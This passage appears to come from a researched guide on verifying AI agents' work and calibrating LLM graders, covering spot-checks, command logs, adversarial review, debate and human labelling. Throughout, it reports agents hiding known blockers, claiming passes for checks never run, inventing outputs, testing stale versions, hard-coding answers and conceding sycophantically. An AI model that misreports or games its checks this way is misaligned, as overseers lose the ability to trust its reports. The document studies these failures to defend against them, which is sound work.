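An agent may also run into an obstacle and leave it out of its report. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report on the models GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, has a section on this headed "Blocker Deception". According to the highlights of that report in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the two models were more likely than the earlier GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work, although they performed about as well on most alignment tests.

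This finding concerns reports of work in general, but the same omission would be especially harmful in a verification report. If the test version of the ticket website won't start, the agent can't check the refund, and unless it reports this, the reader will assume that the refund works. The finding is also a reason not to expect newer models to report more honestly just because they are more capable.

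### Asking the producer to check itself

Adding checking steps to the producer's own instructions often made the work worse in Dudek's experiments. Dudek gave a coding agent the same task and rules each time, such as asking users to confirm any destructive action, and varied how the instructions presented the rules. Every attempt to make the agent verify each rule scored below the best version, and four of the seven experiments were setbacks. In the worst, the agent had to re-read the rules whenever certain patterns appeared in the code, and it scored 1.4 out of 10, compared with 1.82 when it had no special instructions. In another 18 experiments on the wording of a prompt, mandatory checks either had no effect or lowered the score.

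Describing the rules as "constraints, not suggestions" tripled the score. Dudek also recommends checks that don't depend on the model's judgement, such as a script that rejects changes with too little test coverage, but gives no scores for them.

AI Productivity's *Adding Verification Steps to AI Coding Agents Made Them Worse*, a summary of this work, counts 29 controlled experiments, whereas Dudek's own article describes 7 and 18. The summary also misreports two figures from a project in which the agent had marked all ten phases as completed. Dudek found that 32% of the application's endpoints (the addresses at which it accepts requests) validated their input, and that the agent had written 68% of the planned tests. The summary gives these percentages as the shares that were missing.

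The experiments are weak evidence. They reflect one developer's tasks and scoring, and Dudek doesn't report how many times each version ran, so the gap between 1.4 and 1.82 could be chance. When Dudek asked the agent why the checks failed, it replied that it carried them out "ceremonially, not substantively", but a model's explanation of its behaviour can be plausible without identifying the cause.

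Even if the results are correct, they aren't evidence against letting an agent run tests. Running a test gives the agent information it didn't have before, whereas confirming that it has followed a rule only adds more text to the conversation.

### Requiring the command and its output

Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code advises developers to have the agent show evidence, which can be test output, a command and its output, or a screenshot, instead of asserting success. Developers can review this evidence faster than they can repeat the tests, even for sessions that nobody watched. Anthropic's *Building verification loops in Claude Code with skills* (2026) describes a built-in command, /verify, that builds and runs an application and observes the effect of a change.

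A publicly available, unofficial copy of Claude Code's source code contains a stricter prompt for a verification agent. The prompt warns of "verification avoidance", in which the agent finds reasons not to run a check, reads the code, describes what it would test and reports a pass. It lists common excuses, including that the code looks correct and that the producer's tests already pass. For every check, the agent must give the exact command and the output it observed, and a pass without a command counts as a skipped check. The agent may give a partial verdict only when something in its environment prevents a test, not when it is unsure whether it has found a bug.

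The prompt suggests that its writers had seen agents skip checks often enough to guard against it, but it doesn't show how often agents do this or whether the wording helps. The copy is not official documentation, and it doesn't show whether this agent ever ran in the versions that customers used.

For the ticket website, a report that met the standard would include the cancellation request the agent sent an hour before a performance, the server's refusal, and the database entry showing that the ticket was still valid. The statement "the cancellation deadline works" would not count as evidence. With the records, a reader could see what the agent tested and judge whether it was enough.

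The evidence also has to come from the final version of the work. If an agent changes a program after testing it, as some did in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, its log will contain a real command and a passing result, but for an earlier version of the program. A developer can prevent this by recording which version produced each output and repeating the checks after the last change.

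Claude Code also lets a developer require the agent to pass a check before finishing. A script called a Stop hook runs whenever the agent tries to end its turn, and sends it back to work if the check fails. This mostly takes the decision to stop away from the model, but according to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code overrides the script and ends the turn after eight blocks in a row. A run with a completion condition can also stall and stop before meeting that condition. An unattended job may therefore end while still failing its check, so the developer needs to look at the last result.

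### Re-running a few checks at random

An agent that has to supply commands and outputs could still invent them. A developer can guard against this by picking some of the reported checks at random and running them again. Suppose that a report lists 20 checks, that the agent never ran 4 of them, and that the developer re-runs 5. The chance that all five come from the 16 genuine checks is

16/20 × 15/19 × 14/18 × 13/17 × 12/16 ≈ 0.28

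The developer therefore has about a 72% chance of picking at least one check that the agent never ran. In general, if the agent never ran m of N checks and the developer re-runs n, the chance is

1 − C(N − m, n) ÷ C(N, n)

where C again counts the possible choices. For a report with 20 checks:

| Checks re-run | 1 never run | 2 never run | 4 never run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15% | 28% | 51% |
| 5 | 25% | 45% | 72% |
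| 10 | 50% | 76% | 96% |

Spot checks are good at exposing an agent that habitually skips tests. If the agent invents 4 of the 20 checks in every report, the chance that the developer picks none of the invented ones across three reports is about 2%. Spot checks are poor at finding a single invented check, which the developer will miss half the time even after repeating ten of the 20.

Re-running an invented check may also fail to expose it. If the refund works, a refund test that the agent never ran will pass when re-run, just as the agent reported. Suppose that a re-run exposes an invented check only half the time, through different output or a failed test. The chance of catching the agent with five re-runs then drops from 72% to about 43%.

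The software that runs the agent can provide a better check by logging every command. The software has to write this log itself, because an agent that invents a test result could also invent a log entry. A simple program can then compare all 20 reported commands with the log and flag any that the agent never ran, whether or not the feature works. The developer can then use the re-runs only to check whether the recorded results are repeatable.

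### Real tests that prove little

No rule about commands and outputs can ensure that a test is relevant. Anthropic's *Building verification loops in Claude Code with skills* gives sample instructions for creating a web page component, which ask for a test that the component loads without an error. That is a sensible minimum, but a cancel button that did nothing when pressed would pass it.

Fei and colleagues found that in 69.0% of runs the research agents relied on circular validation or similar shortcuts, testing a method in a way it could hardly fail. For example, an agent might generate artificial data containing a pattern and then show that its method detects that pattern. The command and its output would be genuine, but they wouldn't show that the method works on real data.

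One reported case would satisfy almost any rule that requires evidence. An agent was asked to search for the best configuration of an error-correcting code for quantum computers. Its program contained a real search, but by default it skipped the search and returned a stored answer. Running a program is a better check than reading its code, but a verification agent that ran this one would see a valid result. To discover that no search had taken place, it would also have to trace which part of the code had run.

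Even good tests may check only part of what makes work acceptable. For its *Research Update* of August 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from two open-source software projects. In 38% of runs, the agent passed hidden tests written by the people who originally did the tasks. But when researchers reviewed 15 of its submissions by hand, none was ready for the projects to adopt as it stood.

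Four of those 15 had passed the tests. Of the four, one still had a fault in its core function and three had inadequate documentation. The researchers estimated that these four needed another 26 minutes of work on average. Only one of the 15 submissions included adequate tests for all major parts of the work, so a verification agent that only ran the producer's tests would have left parts of the other 14 unchecked.

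The model is old, the sample is small, and both projects have unusually high standards for documentation and style. The reviewers were also not the projects' maintainers, so the repair times are approximate. Newer agents would probably do better, but testing whether code works still won't show whether its documentation is adequate.

A verification agent can't test some qualities. Claude can't hear, so the evaluator of the music program could operate its controls but couldn't judge how a song sounded. When the agent reports a pass, it should state which parts it did not test, and a person has to judge those.

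Agreeing on the tests in advance, as Anthropic's generator and evaluator did, makes it harder for an agent to pick only convenient ones. But an agreed list can have gaps, and an agent told to look for ways to break the work may find some of them. A developer can also check the tests by breaking a feature on purpose. If they remove the cancellation deadline from the ticket website and all 20 checks still pass, none of them was testing the deadline.

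## Making the grader argue the case against the work

Even a verification agent that finds a real fault may excuse it and approve the work. Developers use adversarial grading to prevent such generosity. A model has to look for, or argue, the case against the work before anyone gives a verdict. This can take four forms:

- The developer tells the grader to be strict. It reads the work and gives a verdict as before, but the prompt asks for a harsh critic.
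- The developer tells the grader to refute the work. It looks for proof of a fault, such as an input that makes a program fail, and passes the work only if it finds none.
- A critic checks the reviewer. The reviewer lists faults, the critic challenges the list, and the reviewer defends or withdraws each fault before anyone acts on it.
- An adjudicator hears both sides. An advocate argues for the work, a challenger argues against it, and the adjudicator decides.

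Any of these adversarial methods can catch more bad work, but so can a grader that fails more of everything. An evaluation of an adversarial method must therefore also measure how much good work the method fails.

### A harsher prompt

Overton tried the simplest form of adversarial grading in *LLM-as-a-Judge*, an undated article. Four models had classified 400 texts as positive, neutral or negative and explained their choices. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B then scored the explanations from 1 to 5 on nine criteria, such as coherence and factuality. Its scores were generous, and every model averaged 5.00 for relevance. When Overton added three lines to the prompt, starting with "Act as an extremely harsh, but fair evaluator", the averages fell on almost every criterion. Most fell by less than a third of a point, but the grader's average score for the coherence of its own explanations fell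 from 4.86 to 3.63.

Overton takes the wider spread of scores as a sign of more discerning grading. But no human scored the explanations, so the lower scores may be no more accurate than the higher ones. The test included Command A, which was good at the classification task, and Gemma 3, which was poor at it. Across the nine criteria, the gap between their average scores grew only from 0.02 to 0.04 points. A poor classifier can still write a clear explanation, so a large gap wasn't inevitable, but such a small increase is very weak evidence that the harsher grader was more discerning.

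The wording of its instructions can make a grader more or less strict. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) replaced a strict safety rubric with a lenient one, and four models changed between 32% and 71% of their verdicts. At least 99% of the changes went from "unsafe" to "safe". The choice of model matters too. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that two graders with the same prompt and settings but different underlying models disagreed on 36.5% of ambiguous items.

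### Strictness and discernment

Signal detection theory separates a grader's strictness from its ability to tell good work from bad. It assumes that the grader forms an impression of each piece of work and passes the work if that impression is above some threshold. Good work makes a better impression on average, but the two groups overlap. The theory's measure of discernment is d′ ("d-prime"), the distance between the two groups' averages in units of their spread. Strictness is the position of the threshold. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formula, which for a grader becomes

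d′ = z(TPR) − z(1 − TNR)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) uses the same measure for graders that accept or reject answers.

The lenient grader in the first worked example passes 96% of the good work and 75% of the bad, so

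d′ = z(0.96) − z(0.75) = 1.75 − 0.67 = 1.08

Suppose a harsher prompt raises the grader's TNR from 25% to 60% only by raising the threshold. The grader now passes 40% of the bad work, and z(0.40) is −0.25. If d′ is still 1.08, then z(TPR) is 1.08 − 0.25 = 0.83, so the TPR is about 80%. An adversarial method that reaches a TNR of 60% has therefore improved the grader's judgement only if the TPR stays above about 80%.

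| Per 1,000 outputs, 75 of them bad | Lenient | Merely stricter | More discerning |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPR | 96% | about 80% | 92% |
| TNR | 25% | 60% | 60% |
| Bad work failed | 19 | 45 | 45 |
| False alarms | 37 | 185 | 74 |
| d′ | 1.08 | 1.08 | 1.66 |
| Youden's J | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.52 |

The grader that is only stricter catches 26 more bad outputs and raises 148 more false alarms, almost six for each extra catch. That could still be worthwhile if a bad output might injure someone or if bad outputs are common. If 40% of the outputs were bad, the same change would catch 140 more of them and raise 96 more false alarms.

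Youden's J nearly doubles between the first two columns, although the grader is no better at separating good work from bad. J measures a grader's performance at its current threshold, while d′ estimates its ability to separate the two regardless of threshold. In the earlier results on feedback for student programs, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a much higher J than the lenient grader, but its d′ was 1.07, so it was apparently just stricter. The 14-grader panel with a four-vote veto had a lower J than Gemini but a slightly higher d′, at 1.20.

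These calculations assume that impressions of good and bad work both follow a normal curve with the same spread, so the 80% figure is only a rough benchmark. Bad work may well vary more, because it ranges from small slips to complete failures. Raising the threshold would lower the TPR to about 64% if the spread for bad work were one and a half times that for good work, and to about 85% if it were three quarters of that for good work.

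To avoid the assumption, a developer can ask the grader for a score and apply different pass marks to it, as *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) advises. This shows every combination of TPR and TNR that the grader can reach by changing only its strictness. An adversarial method improves the judgement if it has a higher TPR than the ordinary grader at the same TNR. Otherwise, the developer could do just as well by raising the ordinary grader's pass mark.

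The figures in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* allow a rough version of this test. In one set of programs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 41.5% of the correct ones and 6.6% of the buggy ones when given a short prompt. With a longer prompt that also required it to explain and repair any fault, it passed 37.7% and 5.4%. Its d′ was 1.29 with both prompts. Gemini 2.0 Flash's d′ was 1.66 with the short prompt and 1.69 with the long one. The extra work made both models stricter but barely improved their ability to tell correct programs from buggy ones.

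GPT-4o reacted much more strongly. On a set of 164 pairs of programs, its false alarms rose from 26.2% to 73.2%. It rejected 77 more correct programs and caught only four more buggy ones. Its false passes fell to zero, which makes d′ infinite, so the formula can't be used here.

Farrag later found wrong labels in this material, which probably make all these models look worse at telling correct programs from faulty ones than they were. The comparison between prompts is more reliable, because each model graded the same programs with both prompts. Farrag's own results with newer models follow the same pattern. Their average rates imply a d′ of about 4.1 when the models gave only a verdict and 4.0 when they also explained and repaired the program.

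### Trying to refute the work

Telling the grader to refute the work sets a higher standard than telling it to be strict, because general doubt is not a refutation. The grader has to produce something others can check, such as a failing input, a contradicted requirement or a missing step in a proof.

Agarwal (2026), in *Refute-or-Promote*, describes a 31-day search for defects in software and technical standards. Here the work under review was itself a report of a possible flaw, so a false pass meant accepting a flaw that didn't exist. The final version of the procedure had four stages:

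1. One agent argued that the flaw was real and two tried to disprove it. The two opponents saw the claim but not the first agent's reasoning, which might have influenced them.
2. If the report survived, two agents argued for it and three against it, with different amounts of background information.
3. An agent tested the claim by running the software, where this was possible.
4. A model from another developer read a short summary and made its own criticism.

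The process rejected about 79% of roughly 171 reports of security flaws. The search led to four entries in the public register of software vulnerabilities, so some of the surviving reports were right. However, Agarwal didn't measure how many real flaws the process rejected or repeat it with any stage removed. The process also changed during the search, and one person ran the whole project, so the instruction to refute may explain only part of the result.

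Ten reviewers unanimously agreed that OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had a flaw that would let an attacker decrypt messages by sending the library malformed messages and comparing its responses. More than 80 agents worked on that search, including some assigned to find objections. Then a new agent compiled the library, ran three test cases, and found that the responses were identical. The reviewers had all made the same false assumption about how the library handled a wrong key.

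In the other case, reviewers unanimously rejected a real flaw in a colour-management library because they thought an attacker would need a file of at least 174 megabytes, which nobody could plausibly deliver. Another agent, assigned to argue that the flaw was real, found a 4.8-kilobyte file that triggered it.

A grader's failure to refute a piece of work is weak evidence that the work is correct, even when the grader tries hard. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026), a system for research in mathematics, has its reviewers look for counterexamples, circular arguments, missing assumptions and gaps between what a proof shows and what it claims. It attaches their findings to each proposed proof, but according to its documentation, a clean record may only mean that the tests were weak.

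*Theorist Toolbox* (2026) reports similar limits in economic theory. Some of its verifier's objections were differences in convention or demands for unnecessary generality, and a person had to sort them from the genuine ones. The verifier would also miss a mistaken lemma that both it and the producer accepted. The author therefore treats each objection as a lead for a person to investigate.

Another model can do some of that sorting. In *CMASS* (2026), a set of questions for testing search agents, one agent looks for rival answers and other readings of each question. A separate verifier reads the cited passages and decides whether each objection holds. A question goes back for one repair after a confirmed objection and is excluded after a second. A human author then inspects the remaining questions.

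### A critic for the reviewer

*Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026) puts a critic between the reviewer and the producer. The producer writes a program or plan, which stays unchanged while the other two models argue about it. The reviewer lists possible faults. The critic decides whether each is real and adds any the reviewer missed, and the reviewer responds. They continue until they agree, for at most five rounds. The producer then revises the work, and the process repeats until the reviewer and critic agree immediately that they see no faults. All three roles used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

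Qiu and Gill compared this method with several others, including MARS, in which three reviewers work separately and a fourth model combines their verdicts.

| Method | LiveCodeBench, 105 programming tasks | SWE-PRBench, 100 pull requests (F1) | SWE-bench Verified, 500 repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 77% | – | 71.6% |
| Self-review | 77% | – | – |
| One reviewer | 77% | 0.495 | – |
| Two separate reviewers | 75% | 0.503 | – |
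| MARS | 82% | 0.501 | 72.6% |
| Adversarial Review | 87% | 0.457, or 0.533 with a revised prompt | 75.2% |

(One passage of the paper gives MARS 85% on the programming tasks, but the table of results gives 82%, which also fits the five-point gap that the paper reports.)

On the programming tasks, Adversarial Review solved about ten more problems than a single reviewer or self-review. The argument between the models may not be the only reason, because Adversarial Review could send a program back repeatedly, while the single reviewer prompted only one revision. A fairer comparison would give one reviewer the same number of revisions and amount of computation.

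The result was the opposite for pull requests, which are proposed changes to a software project. Here the models only wrote review comments, and GPT-5.2 matched these with comments from human reviewers. The first version of Adversarial Review did worst. Qiu and Gill describe two cases that show what went wrong.

In one case, the reviewer found a real bug and added two or three tentative concerns. The critic accepted them all and added another speculative one. GPT-5.2 classified three of the five final comments as fabricated. In the other case, the reviewer approved a change and the critic raised a real bug. The reviewer replied confidently but cited no code, and the critic conceded, so the final review omitted the bug. MARS, whose reviewers never talk to each other, caught that bug.

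The second case resembles sycophancy, except that the critic gave way to another model instead of a user. Because of the instruction to reach agreement, the reviewer's confidence mattered more than its evidence.

Qiu and Gill changed only the prompts. The critic now had to choose one of three labels:

- It could agree with the review.
- It could disagree on evidence, and cite the code that contradicted a reported fault.
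- It could disagree out of concern, and explain an objection that it couldn't prove from the code.

If the critic cited code, the reviewer had to revise the reported fault. If the critic only had a concern, the reviewer had to cite code that confirmed or refuted the fault, then keep or drop it accordingly. The F1 score rose to 0.533, the highest of any method.

The size of that improvement is uncertain. Qiu and Gill devised the new rules after studying failures on these 100 pull requests, then measured the improvement on the same ones, so the rules may fit this set better than others. The score also treats the human comments as complete, so if the model reported a real bug that the human reviewer missed, it would count as an error.

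On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, Adversarial Review solved 18 more of the 500 tasks than the same agent without review, but used about 4.5 times as many tokens. Its effect varied by task. In one task, a reset command was wiping out settings in a charting library. The other methods restored the settings after the reset, which left the cause in place and failed the hidden tests. In Adversarial Review, the reviewer made the same mistake, but the critic noticed it and the producer fixed the reset command.

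In another task, the agent had to add one option to a program that writes tables. The reviewer asked what would happen if a user called a separate reading function. The task didn't require changing that function, but the critic didn't reject the question. The producer rewrote more of the program than necessary, and the result failed tests that the simple version passed.

A second model can also defend the work against the reviewer. In Zou, Ansari and colleagues' *DIAGPaper* (2026), several reviewer agents look for weaknesses in a research paper, and an author agent contests each one by citing the paper, for up to three rounds. In one example, a reviewer agent complained that a paper lacked experiments with other ways of training its model. The author agent pointed out that the paper explained and tested its choice, and the system dropped the complaint.

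Only about 40% of the criticisms survived this process. Zou and colleagues then compared the system's output with weaknesses that conference organisers had confirmed as valid. Removing the author agent lowered F1 from 50.2 to 45.2, a larger drop than removing any other component caused. The defence must therefore have removed more bad criticisms than good ones, at least by this measure.

Even so, the surviving criticisms were often too demanding. Three doctoral students examined a sample of weaknesses that the original reviewers had not raised, and found that 71.4% of DIAGPaper's errors were unreasonable demands, such as calls for large additional experiments. Some demanded that a paper already cover a topic it had listed as future work. An author agent can quote the paper to refute a false statement, but not to show that a demand is excessive.

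### Writing down the evidence before the argument

A critic that backs down too easily might do better if it recorded its evidence before it heard the reply. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (Bui, 2026) tested this idea by having a simulated user challenge agents' work. Before reading the challenge, the agent listed its main claims, the checks that supported them and its confidence in each. It then followed a rule. If it was confident and the complaint was vague, it kept the work and asked which case had failed. If the complaint was specific, it investigated. If it had little confidence in a claim, it fixed the problem or asked for details.

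In the main comparison, five Gemini models each handled 20 finished reports or calculations. Fifteen were correct but received mistaken criticism, and five were flawed and received a valid correction. A false reversal occurs when a model spoils correct work after mistaken criticism.

| When the agent recorded its claims | False reversals | Flawed work fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 54.7% (41 of 75) | 96% (24 of 25) |
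| After reading the criticism | 45.3% (34 of 75) | 96% (24 of 25) |
| Before reading the criticism | 12.0% (9 of 75) | 92% (23 of 25) |

The timing of the record mattered more than the record itself. Bui's explanation is that an agent that has already read an objection writes a weaker record that agrees with the objection. In a related experiment on software patches, a complaint with no supporting evidence lowered the agents' confidence by about the same amount whether the code was right or wrong.

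Bui also tested whether the method merely made agents stubborn, which would be like making a grader merely strict. The experiment used exam questions with equal numbers of valid and mistaken hints. Prompts that told the agent to stand firm made it reject more mistaken hints, but also more valid ones. For every model tested, recording claims first balanced rejecting mistaken hints against accepting valid ones at least as well as the best of those prompts. This suggests that the method made agents better at telling valid hints from mistaken ones.

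The record needs to be based on real checks. When agents had no tools, their notes on evidence often contained filler such as "checked manually", which slightly lowered accuracy. The strongest model in the main comparison, Gemini 4.0 Argon, did not benefit from the record, making no false reversals without it and one with it. All the models tested were Gemini models, and the mistaken criticism was usually a brief objection with no failing case. The experiments did not test the method on a critic arguing with a reviewer, where the replies would be longer and more persuasive.

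### Debate and a proposed hearing

Before LLMs were used as graders, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two systems argue for different answers, and a person picks the winner. Each system can win by exposing the other's false claims. The proposal assumes that lies are harder to defend than to expose.

Khan and colleagues tested this in 2024 with questions about stories that the debaters could read but the judges couldn't. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. For language model judges, the figures were 76% and 48%. In the same year, Kenton and colleagues tried debate on more kinds of task. Debate reliably beat having a single adviser argue for an answer that might be wrong. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, it helped when the debaters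 had information that the judge lacked, but results on other tasks were mixed.

An ordinary grader can usually read all the work itself, so these experiments offer only limited support for using debate in grading. The case for debate is stronger when the work is too long or technical for the grader to examine in full, because an opponent can point the grader to the important passage.

In 2024, OpenAI described another approach, training a model called CriticGPT to find bugs in code. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred its criticisms to those of human reviewers 63% of the time, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. Human reviewers working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

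Agarwal cites more recent work on how debate can fail. A 2025 paper by Wynn, Satija and Hadfield found that debate between models can lower accuracy, and in research from 2026, one persuasive agent could overturn a majority. A similar problem occurred in Adversarial Review, where a confident reply defeated a correct objection.

Wahi proposes a more controlled hearing for grading code, with four roles:

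1. An examiner lists the facts, such as which resources the program acquires and releases, what it does with errors, and which tests exist. It may not give a score or comment on quality.
2. An advocate argues for the highest score that those facts support.
3. A challenger argues the opposing case. If it establishes certain faults, an automatic limit applies to the score.
4. An adjudicator checks the challenger's findings against the examiner's list, weighs both arguments and sets the scores, giving its reasons first.

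A program can score at most 2 out of 5 for robustness if it has a confirmed serious resource leak or a failure it doesn't handle. It can score at most 2 for maintainability if it has uncontrolled shared data or is all in one file. If any individual score is 3 or less, the overall score can't be higher than the lowest individual score.

Wahi's single grader gave a 4 for robustness to the program that never released its memory. Under the new design, the examiner would record the unreleased memory. The advocate could praise the program's conventional style, but once the adjudicator had confirmed the leak, the program could not score above 2 for robustness. The challenger would only have to show that the fault exists, not persuade a lenient grader that it is serious.

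Wahi has not tested the design and does not claim that it works better than a single grader. Earlier results give some reason for doubt, because score limits in a single grader's prompt had not helped. Exact agreement with the reference scores was 46.3% both at the start and with a limit for one kind of memory leak, and fell to 42.6% after a later round added a limit for another kind. A model can ignore a limit that exists only as an instruction, but an ordinary program could enforce it by lowering any score above 2 once the adjudicator has confirmed the fault.

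Automatic limits could also make false alarms worse. If the challenger mistakes a deliberate design choice for a leak and the adjudicator agrees, a program that deserves 5 would get 2. The design needs four model calls where a single grader needs one, and Wahi warns that the two sides might fail to address each other's arguments and still produce a lenient verdict. A useful experiment would compare the design with a single grader at the same TNR, since the limits will lower scores whether or not they improve judgement.

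### The cost in false alarms

Someone has to deal with every reported fault, real or not. Agarwal describes how AI-generated reports of security flaws overwhelmed the maintainers of curl, a program for transferring data. Fewer than 5% of the reports to the project were right, and it closed its programme that rewarded people for finding flaws. In March 2026 HackerOne, a company that runs such programmes, paused another because volunteers could not keep up with the reports.

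A study of AI reviews of scientific papers shows that better instructions need not produce so many false alarms. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in copies of 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. They tested each of three models with a one-sentence request for a referee's report and with a 978-line prompt that explained how to check mathematics, numbers, citations and general consistency. To count false alarms, they also had the models review unaltered copies, and checked the reported faults using computer algebra, short programs and panels of language models.

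| Reviewer and field | Planted errors found, short → long prompt | Reported faults judged false, short → long prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, astrophysics | 36.7% → 53.3% | 1.0% → 5.2% |
| GPT-5.5, astrophysics | 60.5% → 61.3% | 8.7% → 3.4% |
| GPT-5.5, machine learning | 63.9% → 81.1% | 9% → 13% |

The last column gives the share of reported faults that were clearly false, not the share of good papers that a grader would fail. For GPT-5.5 on machine learning, the longer prompt lowered the number of false reports from 12 to 9, but their share rose because total reports fell from 131 to 69.

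A low share of false reports doesn't guarantee a fair verdict. GPT-5.5's 69 reports average 4.6 per unaltered paper. A grader that failed every paper with a reported fault would probably fail nearly all of them, even though most of the reports were not clearly false. Published papers usually have some minor faults, so a developer who turns a list of criticisms into a pass or fail needs a rule for how serious a fault must be to fail a paper.

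Some faults are much harder to report reliably than others. The stronger systems' reports of mathematical errors were false 30% of the time for astrophysics papers and 67% of the time for machine learning papers, compared with only 3% for general criticisms. A developer could therefore require a calculation for every claimed mathematical error and accept general criticisms more readily.

The long prompt worked best with an agent that could run programs. With it, Claude Code, using Claude Opus 4.7, found 61.0% of the planted errors in astrophysics, up from 28.8% with the short prompt, and 73.3% in machine learning, up from 34.4%. A smaller share of its reports were false in both fields. In astrophysics, the agent read the paper and replied when given the short prompt, but wrote and ran 21 scripts when given the long one. Strictness alone can't explain why it found more errors with fewer false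 reports. The scripts gave it evidence it would not have had from reading. The panels that judged the results were mostly language models, and a person checked their decisions on planted errors for only one paper, so the exact rates are less certain than the direction of the change.

False alarms about code often rest on much weaker evidence. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* sorted 4,190 explanations that models gave for rejecting programs labelled correct. Almost half (48.2%) claimed a mistake in the program's logic, often without giving an example that showed it. Another 14.1% added a requirement that wasn't in the task, 13.2% claimed an error at a boundary, such as the first or last item in a list, and 11.7% misread the task. Complaints about style were rare. Some of these rejections were probably right, given the wrong labels that Farrag found, but requiring a failing example would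 have exposed many of the others.

Jin and Chen propose using the reviewer's suggested repair to test its objection. A program runs the original and the repaired version on the same tests, including extra tests derived from the task. If the original fails a test and the repair passes it, the result supports the objection. If both pass every test, the reviewer has probably changed something that wasn't broken, although a real fault that the tests don't cover would produce the same result.

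## Measuring and correcting a grader with human labels

A developer can settle an objection to code by running a repaired program, but there is no such test for a summary or a reply to a customer. For these, the developer has to compare the grader's verdicts with people's, which is called human calibration. The developer can then adjust the grader until it agrees better with people, or leave it alone and correct the totals it reports. Both approaches require estimates of TPR and TNR, and a good estimate of TNR takes many human labels because bad work is usually scarce.

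### One calibration from start to finish

Suppose an energy company uses a language model to answer customers' questions about their bills, and an LLM grader passes or fails each answer. To find out how far it can trust the grader, the company randomly samples 400 of the answers the grader handles in normal use. Test answers written by hand would be easier to collect, but a grader may grade them differently, as the experiments on self-attribution bias showed.

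People who understand billing then label each answer as good or bad, using the same criteria as the grader. They don't see the grader's verdicts, because a labeller who knows the grader passed an answer may check it less carefully, which would make the grader seem more accurate than it is. At least two people label some of the answers independently, so the company can see how often labellers disagree.

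Suppose they label 30 answers bad and 370 good. The grader failed 8 of the 30, a TNR of 27%, and passed 355 of the 370, a TPR of 96%. Someone reads the 37 disagreements. If the grader passed answers that quoted last year's prices, it needs the current price list. If people failed answers for being curt and the criteria don't mention tone, the criteria need changing. Sometimes the label is wrong. The company should also recheck some cases where people and the grader agreed, because correcting labels only where they conflict with the grader would make it look more accurate than it is.

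Software can corrupt labels too. Wahi describes a program that converted contract reviewers' feedback into labels. When it didn't find a certain phrase, it recorded the clause as acceptable, even if the reviewer's comment described a violation. An agent lost marks for correctly pointing out that one contract lacked compulsory tax clauses. An automatic optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions to improve its score.

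After changing the grader, the company tests it on labels it didn't use to make the changes. Otherwise it can't tell a better grader from one that merely fits those 37 cases. But if it had set aside half of its 400 labels for this test, they would have covered only about 15 bad answers.

### How many bad outputs a test needs

The number of bad outputs needed to estimate a TNR with 95% confidence is roughly

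bad outputs = 1.96² × TNR × (1 − TNR) ÷ margin²

Estimating a TNR near 25% with a margin of 10 percentage points requires about 72 bad outputs (3.84 × 0.1875 ÷ 0.01). If 7.5% of outputs are bad, people have to label about 960 random outputs to find that many. With only 15 bad outputs, the margin is about 22 points, so if the measured TNR is 25%, the true TNR could be anywhere from about 3% to 47%.

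Jain and colleagues estimate that labelling the comments from five of their six producers took 200 hours. That is about 2.4 minutes per comment, so 960 labels would take 38 hours. Most of that time would be spent on the 888 good outputs, enough to estimate the TPR to within about 1.3 points, which is more precision than most teams need.

A team can save labels by sampling suspected failures more heavily. Suppose the energy company has 10,000 answers, and after 1,000 of them the customer soon wrote in again about the same problem. The company labels 200 of those 1,000 answers and 200 of the other 9,000.

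| | Customer wrote again | Customer did not |
|---|---|---|
| All answers | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Answers labelled | 200 | 200 |
| Bad answers found | 80 | 8 |
| Bad answers the grader failed | 32 | 1 |
| Answers each label stands for | 5 | 45 |

Simply adding up the columns gives a TNR of 33 ÷ 88, or 38%. This is too high, because the sample contains far too many of the failures that customers noticed, and the grader finds those easier to catch. Weighting each label by the number of answers it stands for gives

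TNR = (32 × 5 + 1 × 45) ÷ (80 × 5 + 8 × 45) = 205 ÷ 760 ≈ 27%

The margin is about 13 points, compared with 16 for 400 labels chosen at random. The improvement is modest because the estimate still depends heavily on the eight bad answers in the right-hand column. A warning sign that caught more of the failures would narrow the margin further. Whatever sign the team uses, it has to label some outputs that lack the sign, or the estimate will leave out every failure among them.

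The grader's own verdict is a poor guide, when used alone, to which answers people should label. Labelling only the answers it failed would show which ones it wrongly failed, but none that it wrongly passed. Jain and colleagues suggest concentrating on outputs that several graders disagree about, but about a quarter of the invalid comments in their study were passed by all 14 graders, so the team would still need to label some outputs that every grader passed.

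### Correcting a pass rate

Once a team knows a grader's TPR and TNR, it can estimate how much of the work is really good. Let p be the share of work that the grader passes and θ the share that is good. The earlier formula for the share passed then becomes

p = TPR × θ + (1 − TNR) × (1 − θ)

Collecting the terms that contain θ gives

p = (TPR + TNR − 1) × θ + (1 − TNR)

and solving for θ gives the corrected pass rate:

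θ = (p + TNR − 1) ÷ (TPR + TNR − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening, where an imperfect test gives a misleading count of how many people have a disease. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to LLM graders.

Suppose that the lenient grader from the first worked example, with a TPR of 96% and a TNR of 25%, passes 90% of a producer's work. The corrected rate is

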